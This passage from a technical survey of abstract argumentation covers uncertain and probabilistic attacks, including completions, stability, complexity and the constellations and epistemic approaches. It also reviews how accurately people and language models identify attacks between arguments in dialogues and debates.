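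Uncertainty about attacks sometimes makes a question no harder to decide. A completion and one of its stable extensions containing x are enough to show that x is in some stable extension of some completion, and checking the pair is no harder than checking the extension alone. Similarly, one completion with a stable extension that omits x is enough to disprove the claim that x is in every stable extension of every completion. Questions that mix "some" and "every" are harder. Showing that x is in some stable extension of every completion requires a separate search for each completion.

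Uncertain attacks hurt the grounded semantics most, because its main advantage was that it is easy to compute. A small change to the translation from logical formulas described earlier shows why. Each variable v now attacks its negation without being attacked back, and a new, unattacked argument u has an uncertain attack on v. If that attack is present, v is rejected and its negation is accepted. If it is absent, the reverse holds. The rest of the translation is unchanged, so the final argument t is accepted exactly when every list contains an accepted item. It is therefore possibly accepted exactly when the formula can be true. An extra argument that only t attacks is necessarily accepted exactly when the formula cannot be true.

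No completion in this construction contains a cycle, so the semantics agree on each one, but questions about all the completions together can still be hard.

In practice the difficulty depends on the number of doubtful attacks. Twenty give 2²⁰ completions, about a million, and a computer can work out the grounded extension of each if the debate is modest in size. For larger numbers, *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) points to taeydennae, a program by Niskanen and colleagues that translates the question into a logical formula and gives it to a solver. This is often fast, although the worst case is hard. According to Al Anaissy and colleagues, Niskanen and colleagues also used robustness principles in designing their algorithm. These principles help because the result for one completion can settle many others. For instance, if an argument is rejected in one completion,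 adding attacks on it will not change the grounded extension, so completions that differ only by those added attacks need no separate check.

### Conflicts of unknown direction and linked doubts

A reader who is sure that arguments A and B conflict, but not which attacks which, cannot express this with uncertain attacks alone. There should be three completions, in which A attacks B, B attacks A, or both. Marking both attacks as uncertain adds a fourth, in which A and B do not conflict. Marking one as uncertain and omitting the other rules out the completions that contain the omitted attack, and marking either as certain puts it in every completion.

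Mailly's *rich* incomplete frameworks therefore add a separate relation for conflicts whose direction is unknown. The relation comes from earlier work on argumentation that changes over time. Mailly proves that adding it makes the frameworks more expressive without changing the complexity results, since a procedure that guesses a completion can guess among three options for a pair as easily as among two or four.

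The extra completion can make a claim possibly accepted when it should not be. Suppose that two witnesses, x and y, contradict each other, and that a claim t faces two objections, one answered only by x and the other only by y. Then t is accepted only if both witnesses are. This happens in the extra completion, where neither witness attacks the other, but in none of the other three. So t is possibly accepted in an ordinary incomplete framework but not in a rich one.

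A cruder option is to record every conflict of unknown direction as a mutual attack. In the homework quarrel, that would leave everything undecided. A rich framework keeps the mutual attack as one completion and adds the two in which only one side attacks the other, so it also shows that the verdict depends on the direction of attack.

Uncertain attacks can also depend on one another. Suppose the argument a in the six-argument example contains an ambiguous word. On one reading a attacks b, and on the other c attacks a. Exactly one of the two uncertain attacks is present, which rules out the completions with neither or both. The remaining two completions have the extensions {a, c} and {a, b}, so a is necessarily accepted, which it would not be if the two attacks were treated as independent.

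*Dependencies* express such links and can require, for example, that one item is present whenever another is, that at least one of several is present, or that several are not all present together. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel report a proof by Fazzinga and colleagues that a finite incomplete framework with dependencies can produce any selection of its possible completions.

Dependencies are also useful when nothing determines what counts as an attack. A strict definition and a loose one may differ on dozens of pairs, but choosing a definition settles all of those pairs at once, so there are only two completions to consider. An argument accepted in both is accepted whichever definition the reader adopts. Completions suit this kind of doubt better than a probability would, because they do not require either definition to be correct.

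### Which attacks are worth checking

Mailly and Rossit call a framework *stable* with respect to an argument if nothing that could still come to light would change whether the argument is accepted. They show that stability can be checked by testing whether the argument is either necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted. Once a framework is stable, a reader interested in that argument can stop investigating the doubtful attacks. One of their applications is negotiation, where a negotiator who learns that no further argument could make her preferred offer acceptable can move on to another.

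Daphne Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly stricter notion of stability, which requires an argument to have the same status in every completion. An argument that is rejected in some completions and undecided in others would be stable for Mailly and Rossit but not for her. She combines stability with *relevance*. An uncertain attack is relevant to an argument's status if settling it one way can help make that status stable. Under the grounded semantics, deciding whether an argument is stably accepted is coNP-complete, and deciding whether an uncertain item is relevant to its acceptance is NP-complete.

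In the six-argument example, the attack from e to f is not relevant to any argument, because d, e and f already have stable statuses. The other two uncertain attacks are both relevant to a, which becomes stably accepted as soon as either turns out to be absent. Only the attack from a to b is relevant to the acceptance of b.

The order of checking matters if the reader wants to know all the statuses. If the reader first checks whether a attacks b and finds that it does not, a and b are accepted and c is rejected whether or not c attacks a, so no further check is needed. If a does attack b, the reader must also check whether c attacks a. A reader who starts with the attack from c to a always has to check both.

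Odekerken developed these ideas for the Netherlands Police. In her example, Tom has paid for a tuba that never arrived and wants to know whether he has been scammed. An argument that the delivery failed would defeat the argument that he was scammed, but nobody yet knows whether the delivery failed. Ruling out a failed delivery would make the scam argument stably accepted, so the question is relevant.

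A system on the police website has handled complaints about online trade fraud in this way since September 2019, and hundreds of people use it every day. It has 43 defeasible rules, 30 facts it can ask about and 7 topics it must decide. After reading a complaint, it asks about relevant facts until all seven topics are stable. As in structured argumentation, the uncertainty is about premises rather than attacks. The exact problems are again hard, so Odekerken and colleagues developed an approximate test for stability. The test may miss that a topic is stable, which can lead to unnecessary questions, but it never classifies an unstable topic as stable, so its errors cannot cause a premature verdict.

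Tom can say whether he received a delivery notice, and his answer is fairly easy to verify. When it is unclear whether one statement in a debate attacks another, the question is often harder to settle. Somebody could ask the speaker what she meant or show both statements to more readers, but neither helps much if the readers disagree about what counts as an attack.

### When almost nothing is guaranteed

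A single completion in which an argument is not accepted rules out its necessary acceptance. In the six-argument example, argument a fails to be accepted only when both uncertain attacks are present, and this rules out necessary acceptance whether the chance of both is even or remote. Completions carry no weights, so telling these cases apart requires probabilities.

The standard also depends heavily on how many attacks the reader treats as certain. Moving an attack from certain to uncertain keeps all the old completions and adds new ones, so it can only shorten the list of necessarily accepted arguments and lengthen the list of possibly accepted ones. If no attack is certain, the necessarily accepted arguments are exactly those that no uncertain attack targets, because if y may attack x, there is a completion in which that is the only attack, and x is not accepted in it. Every argument is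 possibly accepted in that case, because one completion contains no attacks.

The result is just as weak if every conflict is certain but its direction is unknown, as with a detector that finds only contradictions between different arguments. In one completion all the attacks are mutual, so the grounded extension contains only arguments without any conflict. For any other argument, some completion directs all its conflicts outwards, so it has no attackers and is accepted. In both extremes, a reader could identify the necessarily and possibly accepted arguments from the list of uncertain attacks, without applying a semantics. Necessary acceptance adds information beyond that list only when some directed attacks are certain, like the attack from d to e that protects f.

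Even then, the guarantee covers only the uncertain arguments and attacks that somebody recorded. Mailly and Rossit assume a finite universe that contains every argument and attack that could come up. In the police system, the rules and questions come in advance from domain knowledge about fraud. An open debate has no such list, and an attack that a reader overlooked is missing from every completion.

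The six arguments form 36 ordered pairs, and the example lists five of them as certain or uncertain attacks. Suppose that exactly one of the other 31 is a missed attack. In 20 of the 31 cases, d and f are still necessarily accepted. In the other 11, the missed attack targets d or f, and the targeted argument is no longer necessarily accepted, whichever argument attacks it. If every unlisted pair is marked as uncertain to guard against missed attacks, nothing is necessarily accepted, because one completion then contains all 36 attacks. Every argument in that completion has an attacker, so its grounded extension is empty.

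## Acceptance when each attack has a probability

The *constellations approach* gives each completion a probability, so it can distinguish a remote possibility from an even chance, which necessary acceptance cannot. An argument's probability of acceptance is the total probability of the completions in which it is accepted. Li, Oren and Norman proposed the method in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks* (2012). Anthony Hunter later contrasted it with an *epistemic* approach, in which a probability measures how strongly somebody believes an argument.

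### Weighing the completions

Li and colleagues start with a probability for each argument and each attack, and assume that these are all independent. If only the attacks are uncertain, the probability of a completion is a product with one factor for each possible attack r: p(r) if the completion contains r, and 1 − p(r) if it does not. An argument's probability of acceptance is then

P(x accepted) = Σ P(completion), summed over the completions that accept x

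Take the arguments a, b and c from the last section again. It is certain that b attacks c. Suppose that a attacks b with probability 0.8 and c attacks a with probability 0.3. Under the grounded semantics, the four completions are:

| Uncertain attacks present | Probability | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | a, b |
| a → b only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | a, c |
| c → a only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | a, b |
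| both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | none |

The probability of acceptance is 0.14 + 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.76 for a, 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 for b, and 0.56 for c. Both a and c have a 0.24 chance of being undecided, but a is never rejected, whereas c has a 0.20 chance of rejection.

These figures also help a reader decide which attack to check. Claim a is accepted if either uncertain attack is absent. The attack from c to a has a 0.7 chance of being absent, and the attack from a to b has only a 0.2 chance, so a reader interested in a should check the attack from c first.

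When arguments are uncertain too, an attack's probability is conditional on both its arguments being present. *Explainable acceptance in probabilistic and incomplete abstract argumentation frameworks* (Alfano, Calautti and colleagues, 2023) describes a lawyer defending John and Peter on a robbery charge. A witness, Harry, will testify with probability 0.8. If he does, his testimony certainly counts against John, but it counts against Peter only with probability 0.2. John's claim of innocence stands with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and Peter's with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84.

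When a semantics allows several extensions, an argument's probability of acceptance also depends on how those extensions are counted. Suppose a diner will have either fish or meat, represented as two arguments that certainly attack each other. Under the preferred semantics, meat is credulously accepted with probability 1 and sceptically accepted with probability 0. Alfano and colleagues think the intuitive answer is 0.5, so they divide each completion's probability among its extensions. They work through the strongly connected components in order and treat the available choices in each as equally likely.

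That is reasonable for a diner, who will certainly eat one or the other, but harder to defend for two witnesses who contradict each other, because both may be wrong. Horty raised this concern about floating conclusions. The grounded semantics does not require this division.

### What a cut-off hides

A simpler method keeps the attacks with a probability above 0.5, drops the others, and applies the semantics once. In the example, this keeps the attack from a to b and drops the one from c to a. Both a and c are then accepted outright, so the result no longer shows the difference between 0.76 and 0.56.

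If the attacks are independent, this cut-off always selects the most probable completion, but that completion may still be very improbable. With twenty uncertain attacks of probability 0.8 each, its probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. This is harmless if most of the other completions give the same verdict, but the cut-off doesn't show whether they do.

A cut-off can also produce a verdict that is probably wrong. Suppose three unattacked arguments each independently attack a claim with probability 0.4. A cut-off above 0.4 drops all three attacks, so the claim is accepted. But the claim should be accepted only if all three attacks are absent, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216.

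### How doubt builds up along a chain

In a debate where each speaker answers only the previous remark, the arguments can be numbered from 1, the opening claim, to n, the last reply, so that argument k + 1 may attack argument k. Each attack is present with probability p, independently of the others, and q(k) is the probability that argument k is accepted.

The last reply has no attacker, so q(n) = 1. Any other argument k fails exactly when argument k + 1 is accepted and the attack from k + 1 to k is present. Whether k + 1 is accepted depends only on attacks later in the debate, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

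q(k) = 1 − p × q(k + 1)

With p = 0.7, the probabilities of acceptance are 1, 0.3, 0.79, 0.447 and 0.687, working back from the last reply. The table compares the opening claim's probability of acceptance in debates of different lengths with the verdict from a cut-off at 0.5, which keeps every attack.

| Replies after the opening claim | Probability of acceptance | Verdict with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
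| 0 | 1 | accepted |
| 1 | 0.3 | rejected |
| 2 | 0.79 | accepted |
| 3 | 0.447 | rejected |
| 4 | 0.687 | accepted |
| 9 | 0.572 | rejected |
| 10 | 0.600 | accepted |

The probabilities converge to the solution of q = 1 − pq, which is 1/(1 + p), or 0.588 here. With a cut-off, the verdict keeps alternating between acceptance and rejection however long the debate is. After nine replies the verdict is rejection, even though the claim is more likely than not to be accepted.

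The rth reply changes the status of the opening claim only if all r attacks between them are present, so adding it raises or lowers the claim's probability of acceptance by exactly pʳ. When every attack is certain, the last reply therefore always decides the outcome, as Dung's saying about the last word suggests. If p is below 1, each further reply has a smaller effect, and the effect shrinks faster when p is lower. With p = 0.7, the first reply changes the probability by 0.7, the second by 0.49 and the tenth by less than 0.03. With p = 0.9, the tenth reply still changes it by 0.35.

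The same method works when an argument has several attackers, provided that the branches leading to them have no arguments in common. The probability that the argument is accepted is then the product of 1 − p × q over all its attackers, where q is the probability that the attacker is accepted. A debate in which every remark answers one earlier remark has this form, so it can be scored with a few multiplications.

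### What exact figures cost

The shortcut fails when branches meet. Suppose an argument s, accepted with probability 0.5, attacks both y and z, which both attack x, and all four attacks are certain. If s is accepted, y and z are rejected and x is accepted. If s is rejected, y and z are accepted and x is rejected. The correct probability for x is therefore 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities that y and z are rejected gives 0.25, because it treats y and z as independent although both depend on s.

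The difficulty of the exact calculation depends first on what is being calculated. Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi, in *On the Complexity of Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation*, found that computing the probability that a given *set* is an extension takes polynomial time for some semantics and is FP^#P-complete for others. #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments of truth values make a formula true. FP^#P contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any #P problem in a single step.

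Admissible sets are among the easy cases. When the arguments are certain and the attacks are independent, the absence of conflict inside a set and its defence against each argument outside it depend on different attacks, so one can calculate their probabilities separately and multiply them. For {a, c} in the example, the attack from c to a must be absent and the attack from a to b must be present, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Computing the probability that a set is a complete extension is FP^#P-complete, because this also depends on attacks among the arguments outside the set and one can no longer treat the conditions separately.

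Scoring a debate usually requires the probability that a given *argument* is accepted. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2018), in *Credulous and skeptical acceptability in probabilistic abstract argumentation*, show that computing this probability is FP^#P-complete under all the common semantics, including the grounded, except in trivial cases. The reason can be seen in the last section's translation from logical formulas, where the argument t is accepted exactly when the formula is true. If each uncertain attack has probability 0.5, all assignments of truth values are equally likely, and t's probability of acceptance is the fraction of them that make the formula true. Calculating that probability is therefore at least as hard as counting those assignments.

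*Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) shows that counting the completions that accept an argument is #P-complete even without cycles of attack. It also presents an algorithm for computing the probability that a given set is a complete extension. The algorithm covers the graph with small overlapping groups of arguments, arranges the groups in a tree, and works up from the leaves, building a table of partial results for each group. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the groups, but only polynomially with the size of the graph.

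Popescu and Wallner tested the algorithm on grids of arguments three to seven wide and up to 150 long, with a 300-second limit. It solved every grid up to five wide, including some with 750 arguments. With ordinary decimal arithmetic, however, it ran out of time on 8 of the 28 grids of width six and 10 of the 28 of width seven. Rounding also caused errors in very small probabilities, four of which came out as zero. The algorithm does not yet calculate the probability that a single argument is accepted, because a direct adaptation would count a completion more than once if several of its extensions contained the argument.

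An approximate answer takes much less computation. Li and colleagues draw completions at random according to the probabilities and record how often the argument is accepted. About 10,000 draws are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many arguments there are. In their tests, which used the grounded semantics and made only the arguments uncertain, sampling became faster than exact calculation at about 13 arguments. Under the grounded semantics each draw is quick to evaluate, so computing time need not be an obstacle to scoring a debate, but justifying the probabilities is harder.

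### Errors that come together

Li and colleagues call independence a "critical simplifying assumption", and *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) also adopts it to simplify the calculations. An example in *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach* (2015) shows how the assumption can fail. John and Mary each come to a party with probability 1/4, but never together. Treating the two events as independent would give a 1/16 chance that both come.

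Attacks inferred from text by a single reader are unlikely to be independent. A reader with a loose idea of attack will report too many throughout the debate, and one who misunderstands a key term will make mistakes wherever the term matters. In the three-argument example, if the uncertain attacks keep their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 but are not assumed to be independent, the chance that both are present can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability of acceptance then lies between 0.70 and 0.90 for a and between 0.50 and 0.70 for c. It remains 0.20 for b, which depends on only one of the attacks.

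The result about chains depends even more on independence. Suppose that the attacks in a chain are either all present, with probability 0.7, or all absent. Each attack still has a probability of 0.7, but the opening claim is accepted with certainty if the number of replies is even and with probability 0.3 if it is odd. Every further reply changes the probability of acceptance by 0.7, however long the chain already is. Distant replies lose their influence only if the errors along the chain are at least partly independent.

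The same problem arises when a probability stands for the share of readers who see an attack. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, recommend the constellations approach partly because people who read the same dialogue may see different relations in it. Suppose seven of ten readers of the homework quarrel see both attacks and three see neither. The parent's demand is accepted in all ten graphs. But giving each attack a probability of 0.7 and multiplying gives the demand a probability of only 0.79, because some completions are graphs that no reader drew. Anyone who has the readers' complete graphs should therefore evaluate each one and average the results.

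A fully general alternative needs a probability for every combination of attacks, which means 1,023 numbers instead of ten for ten uncertain attacks. A compromise is to model only the dependencies one has reason to expect. *Complexity of fundamental problems in probabilistic abstract argumentation* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, 2018) analyses probabilistic frameworks without assuming independence, and Popescu and Wallner explain how their algorithm could handle such dependencies. For example, if one argument is part of another, the larger can't be present without the smaller, so only the three remaining combinations need probabilities. If the definition of an attack is in doubt, a reader can calculate the probabilities under each definition and report each result.

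### When confidence is not a probability

Many language models and classifiers can give a confidence score for each attack they report. These scores are *calibrated* if they match the frequency of correct answers. For example, 80% of the attacks reported with a confidence of 0.8 should be real. A model can satisfy the calibration requirement without satisfying independence, and vice versa.

Some uses of confidence don't need calibration. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a language-model system that labels relations as support or attack by staging a debate between a proponent and an opponent before a judge. Debating every case did not improve on the strongest baseline, but skipping the debate when the first prediction was confident gave the highest score of any method tested, averaged across the categories. This requires only that confident predictions are right more often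 than less confident ones, and that someone chooses a sensible confidence threshold for skipping the debate.

The constellations approach uses the values of the attack probabilities, not only their ranking, so errors in those values can change which claim is more likely to be accepted. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to each of two possible attacks on claim A, and 0.6 to the only possible attack on claim B. If the attackers are themselves unattacked and the attacks are independent, A is accepted with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.40. If the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.6, the model has ranked the attacks correctly, but A's acceptance probability should be 0.64, well above B's 0.40.

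Overconfidence also makes a chain look more decisive than it is. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to attacks that are real 70% of the time, the calculated probability of accepting a claim followed by four replies is 0.91 instead of the correct 0.69.

Errors in attack probabilities near zero are easy to overlook, but they are more common because most pairs of arguments in a long debate are unrelated. In a debate with thirty arguments, if each of the other 29 attacks a given claim with probability 0.02, the chance that none does is only 0.56. If the correct probability is 0.002, the chance is 0.94. A model that slightly overestimates the probability of attack for every pair can therefore make every claim in the debate look doubtful.

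Testing calibration requires pairs of arguments for which it is known whether one attacks the other, preferably from debates like the one being scored. Asking a model the same question many times does not test calibration, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. Where readers define attack differently, the model's probability can only be tested as a prediction of how many readers will see an attack.

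Even a careful test leaves some doubt about each estimated probability. Finding 8 real attacks out of 10 suggests a probability of 0.8, as does finding 800 out of 1,000, but the second estimate is much more reliable. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) records this difference by replacing each probability with a *beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates.

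### Probabilities of belief

The epistemic approach usually treats the attacks in the graph as certain but allows a person to be unsure about the arguments. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Hunter and Thimm define a probability as the degree to which somebody believes that an argument is acceptable. This belief may reflect confidence in the premises, the claim and the inference from the premises to the claim.

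Attacks limit which combinations of beliefs are reasonable. One common condition, *coherence*, is that if x attacks y, their probabilities may not add up to more than 1. In the homework quarrel, if a child believes "there is no school tomorrow" to degree 0.8, the child may believe the demand and the parent's reply to degree 0.2 each at most. These beliefs are coherent, but they favour the argument that the grounded semantics rejects. A further condition could require full belief in the parent's reply because nothing attacks it. Belief in the child's answer would then have to be 0, but coherence would still allow any degree of belief in the demand.

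Because these conditions typically allow many sets of beliefs, the approach often gives a range of probabilities for an argument, where the constellations approach gives a single probability. It can also be easier to compute. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) identifies questions that can be answered in polynomial time by using one number for each argument instead of listing every combination of arguments.

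*A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) combines the two kinds of uncertainty by recording whether an argument is included and, if so, its status. *Belief in attacks in epistemic probabilistic argumentation* (Polberg, Hunter and Thimm, 2017) extends the epistemic approach to attacks.

The epistemic approach suits the study of persuasion. Polberg and Hunter point out that a doctor may win an argument about smoking without convincing the patient to stop. The constellations approach is better suited to scoring a debate from its text, because the doubt is about which attacks the text contains. Using the audience's beliefs would add information from outside the text and could reward a speaker for defending what the audience already thought.

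## How well people and language models identify attacks

A person or a language model has to judge from the text whether one claim attacks another, whether the answer is a probability or a yes or no. Researchers usually test a model's judgments against graphs that human annotators drew, so disagreement among annotators limits how reliable the test can be.

### What readers saw in two dialogues

Polberg and Hunter recruited participants online and showed them written dialogues between two fictional speakers. Out of 156 responses they kept 80, from 69 people who had done well enough in tests of language, attention and comprehension. Half of the 80 concerned this dialogue:

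- A (first speaker): Hospital staff do not need flu shots.
- B (second speaker): Staff are often exposed to the virus, so it would be good for them to have the shots.
- C (first speaker): The virus is only airborne and a mask is enough, so vaccination is unnecessary.
- D (second speaker): The virus also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough.
- E (first speaker): The vaccine causes flu, and it is unreasonable to make healthy people ill.
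- F (second speaker): The vaccine does not cause flu, but people can mistake its side effects for flu.

Participants saw the dialogue in five steps. At each step, they judged whether each later statement was a reason against each earlier one, a reason for it, related in some way they could not specify, or unrelated. Polberg and Hunter had five attacks in mind as the minimum a reader should notice.

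| Intended attack | Attack | Support | Related, unsure how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | 60.5% | 31.5% | 8.0% | 0% |
| C on B | 68.8% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| D on C | 66.7% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| E on B | 53.8% | 16.3% | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| F on E | 52.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

At each step, at most half of the 40 participants marked all the intended attacks. Twelve did so at the last step, and seven did so at every step. Most participants noticed that the statements were connected, but they disagreed about how.

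Polberg and Hunter also measured how much the participants' graphs differed. A pair of statements adds 2 to the distance between two graphs if one participant saw an attack and the other saw support or nothing. It adds 1 if only one of them chose "related, unsure how". At the last step, the average distance was 13.4 out of a possible 30 in the first dialogue, which has 15 pairs, and 22.6 out of a possible 56 in the second, which has 28.

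Annotation projects often report agreement as *kappa*, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Polberg and Hunter's percentages are enough to calculate kappa for the last statement in each dialogue, which every participant judged once. On the five pairs that involve F, the last statement of the first dialogue, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer 37% of the time, compared with 32% expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.07. For the last statement of the second dialogue, it is about 0.15.

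These participants had no training as annotators, and they reached the last statement at the end of a long questionnaire. Polberg and Hunter also analysed a smaller group, 16 people for the first dialogue and 15 for the second, whose graphs came closest to the intended ones. Kappa is higher in this group, at about 0.26 and 0.43, but people selected for agreeing with the same graph are bound to agree more with each other.

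### Which side a statement is on

In the second dialogue, which is about whether the flu vaccine is safe for children, the most common answer for each of the 28 pairs was "attack" if different speakers made the two statements and "support" if the same speaker made both. The same holds for 13 of the 15 pairs in the first dialogue. For the other two (F with A and F with C), the most common answer was that the statements were related in some unclear way.

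Polberg and Hunter explain many of the unintended relations as indirect ones. For example, D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, so D counts indirectly against A. A simpler explanation is that many participants were judging which side each statement was on. This also explains why most of them saw E as attacking D, a relation that no chain of intended attacks produces.

A graph whose attacks are assigned by which side each speaker is on contains very little information about the dispute. If every later statement attacks every earlier one from the other side, grounded semantics accepts everything the last speaker said and rejects everything the other speaker said.

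Some answers depended on unstated premises. In the second dialogue, one speaker says that the vaccine comes only with stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. The other replies that it contains a preservative called thimerosal. This reply is an attack only if a preservative is not a stabiliser. Some participants' explanations showed that they confused the two, and 19% of the answers labelled the reply as support. Polberg and Hunter consider that label justified because it follows from what those participants believed.

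In another case, the missing premise appeared elsewhere in the text. The statement that the vaccine contains mercury compounds does not by itself contradict the claim that it has no poisonous components, so Polberg and Hunter left this attack out of their intended graph. But the same speaker adds in the same step that mercury compounds are poisonous, and 68% of the answers labelled the first statement as an attack. These participants seem to have treated the two statements as one argument, so the disagreement is partly about where one argument ends and the next begins.

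### Debates with their graphs removed

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task. They took debates with annotated graphs, removed the graphs, and presented the arguments as a numbered list in their original order. Three of the debates are the acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, and have 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Another 19 come from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and average 13 arguments each.

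The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. Each had to reason step by step and list every relation it found, with its direction and type (attack or support). A relation counted as correct only if it matched the annotation, including its direction and type. *Precision* is the share of reported relations that are correct, and *recall* is the share of annotated relations that the model reported. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only if both are high.

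| Worked examples in the instructions | F1, *Twelve Angry Men* | F1, DebatePedia |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| one | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| three | 0.56 | 0.71 |

These are averages over the four models. In the best result for the play, precision was 0.56 and recall 0.63, so 44% of the reported relations were wrong and the models missed 37% of the annotated ones. With one worked example, F1 fell from 0.71 for the act with 11 arguments to 0.56 for the act with 39.

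The annotated graphs are sparse. The three acts have 83 arguments and 80 relations, and the DebatePedia debates have 242 arguments and 223 relations. In both collections, the number of relations equals the number of arguments minus the number of debates, as one would expect if every argument except each debate's opening claim responds to exactly one other argument. A model that also reported indirect attacks, like the one from D on A, would lose precision, although participants in Polberg and Hunter's study labelled that relation an attack in more than half of their answers.

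Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the arguments by strength and compared the rankings with those from QuAD, a gradual semantics that lowers an argument's score for strong attackers and raises it for strong supporters. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The best average correlations were 0.35 for the play and 0.46 for DebatePedia, compared with 0.11 for both when the models got plain instructions. The instructions that improved the rankings most were also the ones that helped the models recover the relations between arguments.

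Sanayei and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the order of the arguments by repeating the ranking test with Llama 3 70B on five random orders of each debate. They used only orders in which all the relations ran the same way along the list, so the shuffling mainly separated arguments from the remarks they answered. With three worked examples, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play and from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia. With step-by-step reasoning but no examples, the correlation on the play fell less, from 0.38 to 0.33.

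Sanayei and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the natural flow of dialogue than on the underlying graph. The test covered only rankings, so it does not show how many relations the models would have missed in a shuffled debate. Relying on order is reasonable when most remarks answer the one just before them, but it is a weakness when a speaker returns to a point made half an hour earlier.

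All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models perform. Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models, but training for step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. DeepSeek R1, which was designed for such reasoning, matched the best of the others on the play but ranked arguments worse than all four on DebatePedia, and it often did not follow the required output format. Memorization may also have raised some scores. Both collections had been public for years, and Sanayei and colleagues suspect that worked examples sometimes led models to recall text from their training data.

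### Newer models, different tests

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* includes models up to GPT-5.2 and finds that the GPT family does better than Llama and DeepSeek on two established datasets. It lists unstated premises as one source of difficulty, and they also made the task hard for Polberg and Hunter's participants.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* tests its debate system on student essays with Gemini 2.5 models. In uncertain cases, a proponent and an opponent defend the two most likely of three labels (support, attack and no relation) for two rounds before a judge. The judge is instructed to answer "no relation" unless the text supports a link.

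The test set contains 2,407 pairs of statements, each from a single paragraph, and only 42 of them are attacks. F1 was 0.70 for unrelated pairs, 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack. Debating every pair reduced the attack score to 0.38. The best version averaged 0.585 over the three labels, compared with 0.578 for a single stronger model that did not debate. This small advantage may not hold for other essays, because the confidence threshold was chosen using results on the same 2,407 pairs.

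Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, report much higher scores on about 290 short argumentative texts. GPT-4.1 with extra training on the task reached an average F1 of 0.81 over the same three labels, and ModernBERT, a far smaller model, reached 0.79. Cakar and Kristensson built their test set by adding a sample of unrelated pairs to the annotated relations, which made about 20% of the pairs attacks, compared with below 2% in the essays.

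That difference alone can change the score a lot. Suppose a reader recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 3% of all other pairs. On the essay pairs, the reader would find about 34 of the 42 attacks but also report about 71 false ones, for an attack F1 of 0.46. The same reader would score 0.83 on a set in which 20% of the pairs are attacks. Most pairs in a long debate are also unrelated, so the essays are the better guide to how a model would perform there.

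The highest score, an average F1 of 90.59%, comes from the easiest task. Faugier, Armetta and colleagues obtained it in *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (2024) by training the small model Mistral 7B on debates from the website Kialo. The model received two arguments already known to be related, in the right order, and only had to choose between attack and support.

*ArgBench* (2026) also gives models ready-made pairs of arguments when it tests how well they label relations. In a raw debate, somebody must first decide which stretches of text are arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system scored substantially higher when it received the annotators' text units, so they consider finding those units, rather than classifying relations, the main bottleneck.

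### Attacks read from log-probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* uses these probabilities to measure the strength of a relation. The usual alternative is to ask the model directly for a label and a strength.

The method pairs each argument with every earlier one and compares the model's probabilities for the words "attack", "support" and "unrelated". It records an attack if the probability of "attack" is greater than the other two combined, and uses the difference as the attack's strength. The rule for support is the same. For instance, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the strength of the attack is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

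The March 2026 study tested this on ten debates that its authors had created, each with about ten arguments, using the model Qwen2.5 7B. It had no annotated graph to compare the results with, so it counted how often a speaker appeared to attack their own arguments or support an opponent's.

| | Log-probabilities | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled attack | 45.60% | 32.64% |
| Attacks on the same author's arguments | 7.17% | 17.75% |
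| Pairs labelled support | 34.72% | 45.60% |
| Supports for another author's arguments | 1.08% | 14.93% |

The second and fourth rows give shares of the attacks and supports found. In a debate about a carbon tax, for example, direct prompting wrongly labelled one speaker's point about costs to households as an attack on his own earlier remark about economic reality. The log-probability method did not. The difference is smaller as a share of all pairs, at 3.3% against 5.8%, because the log-probability method reports more attacks overall.

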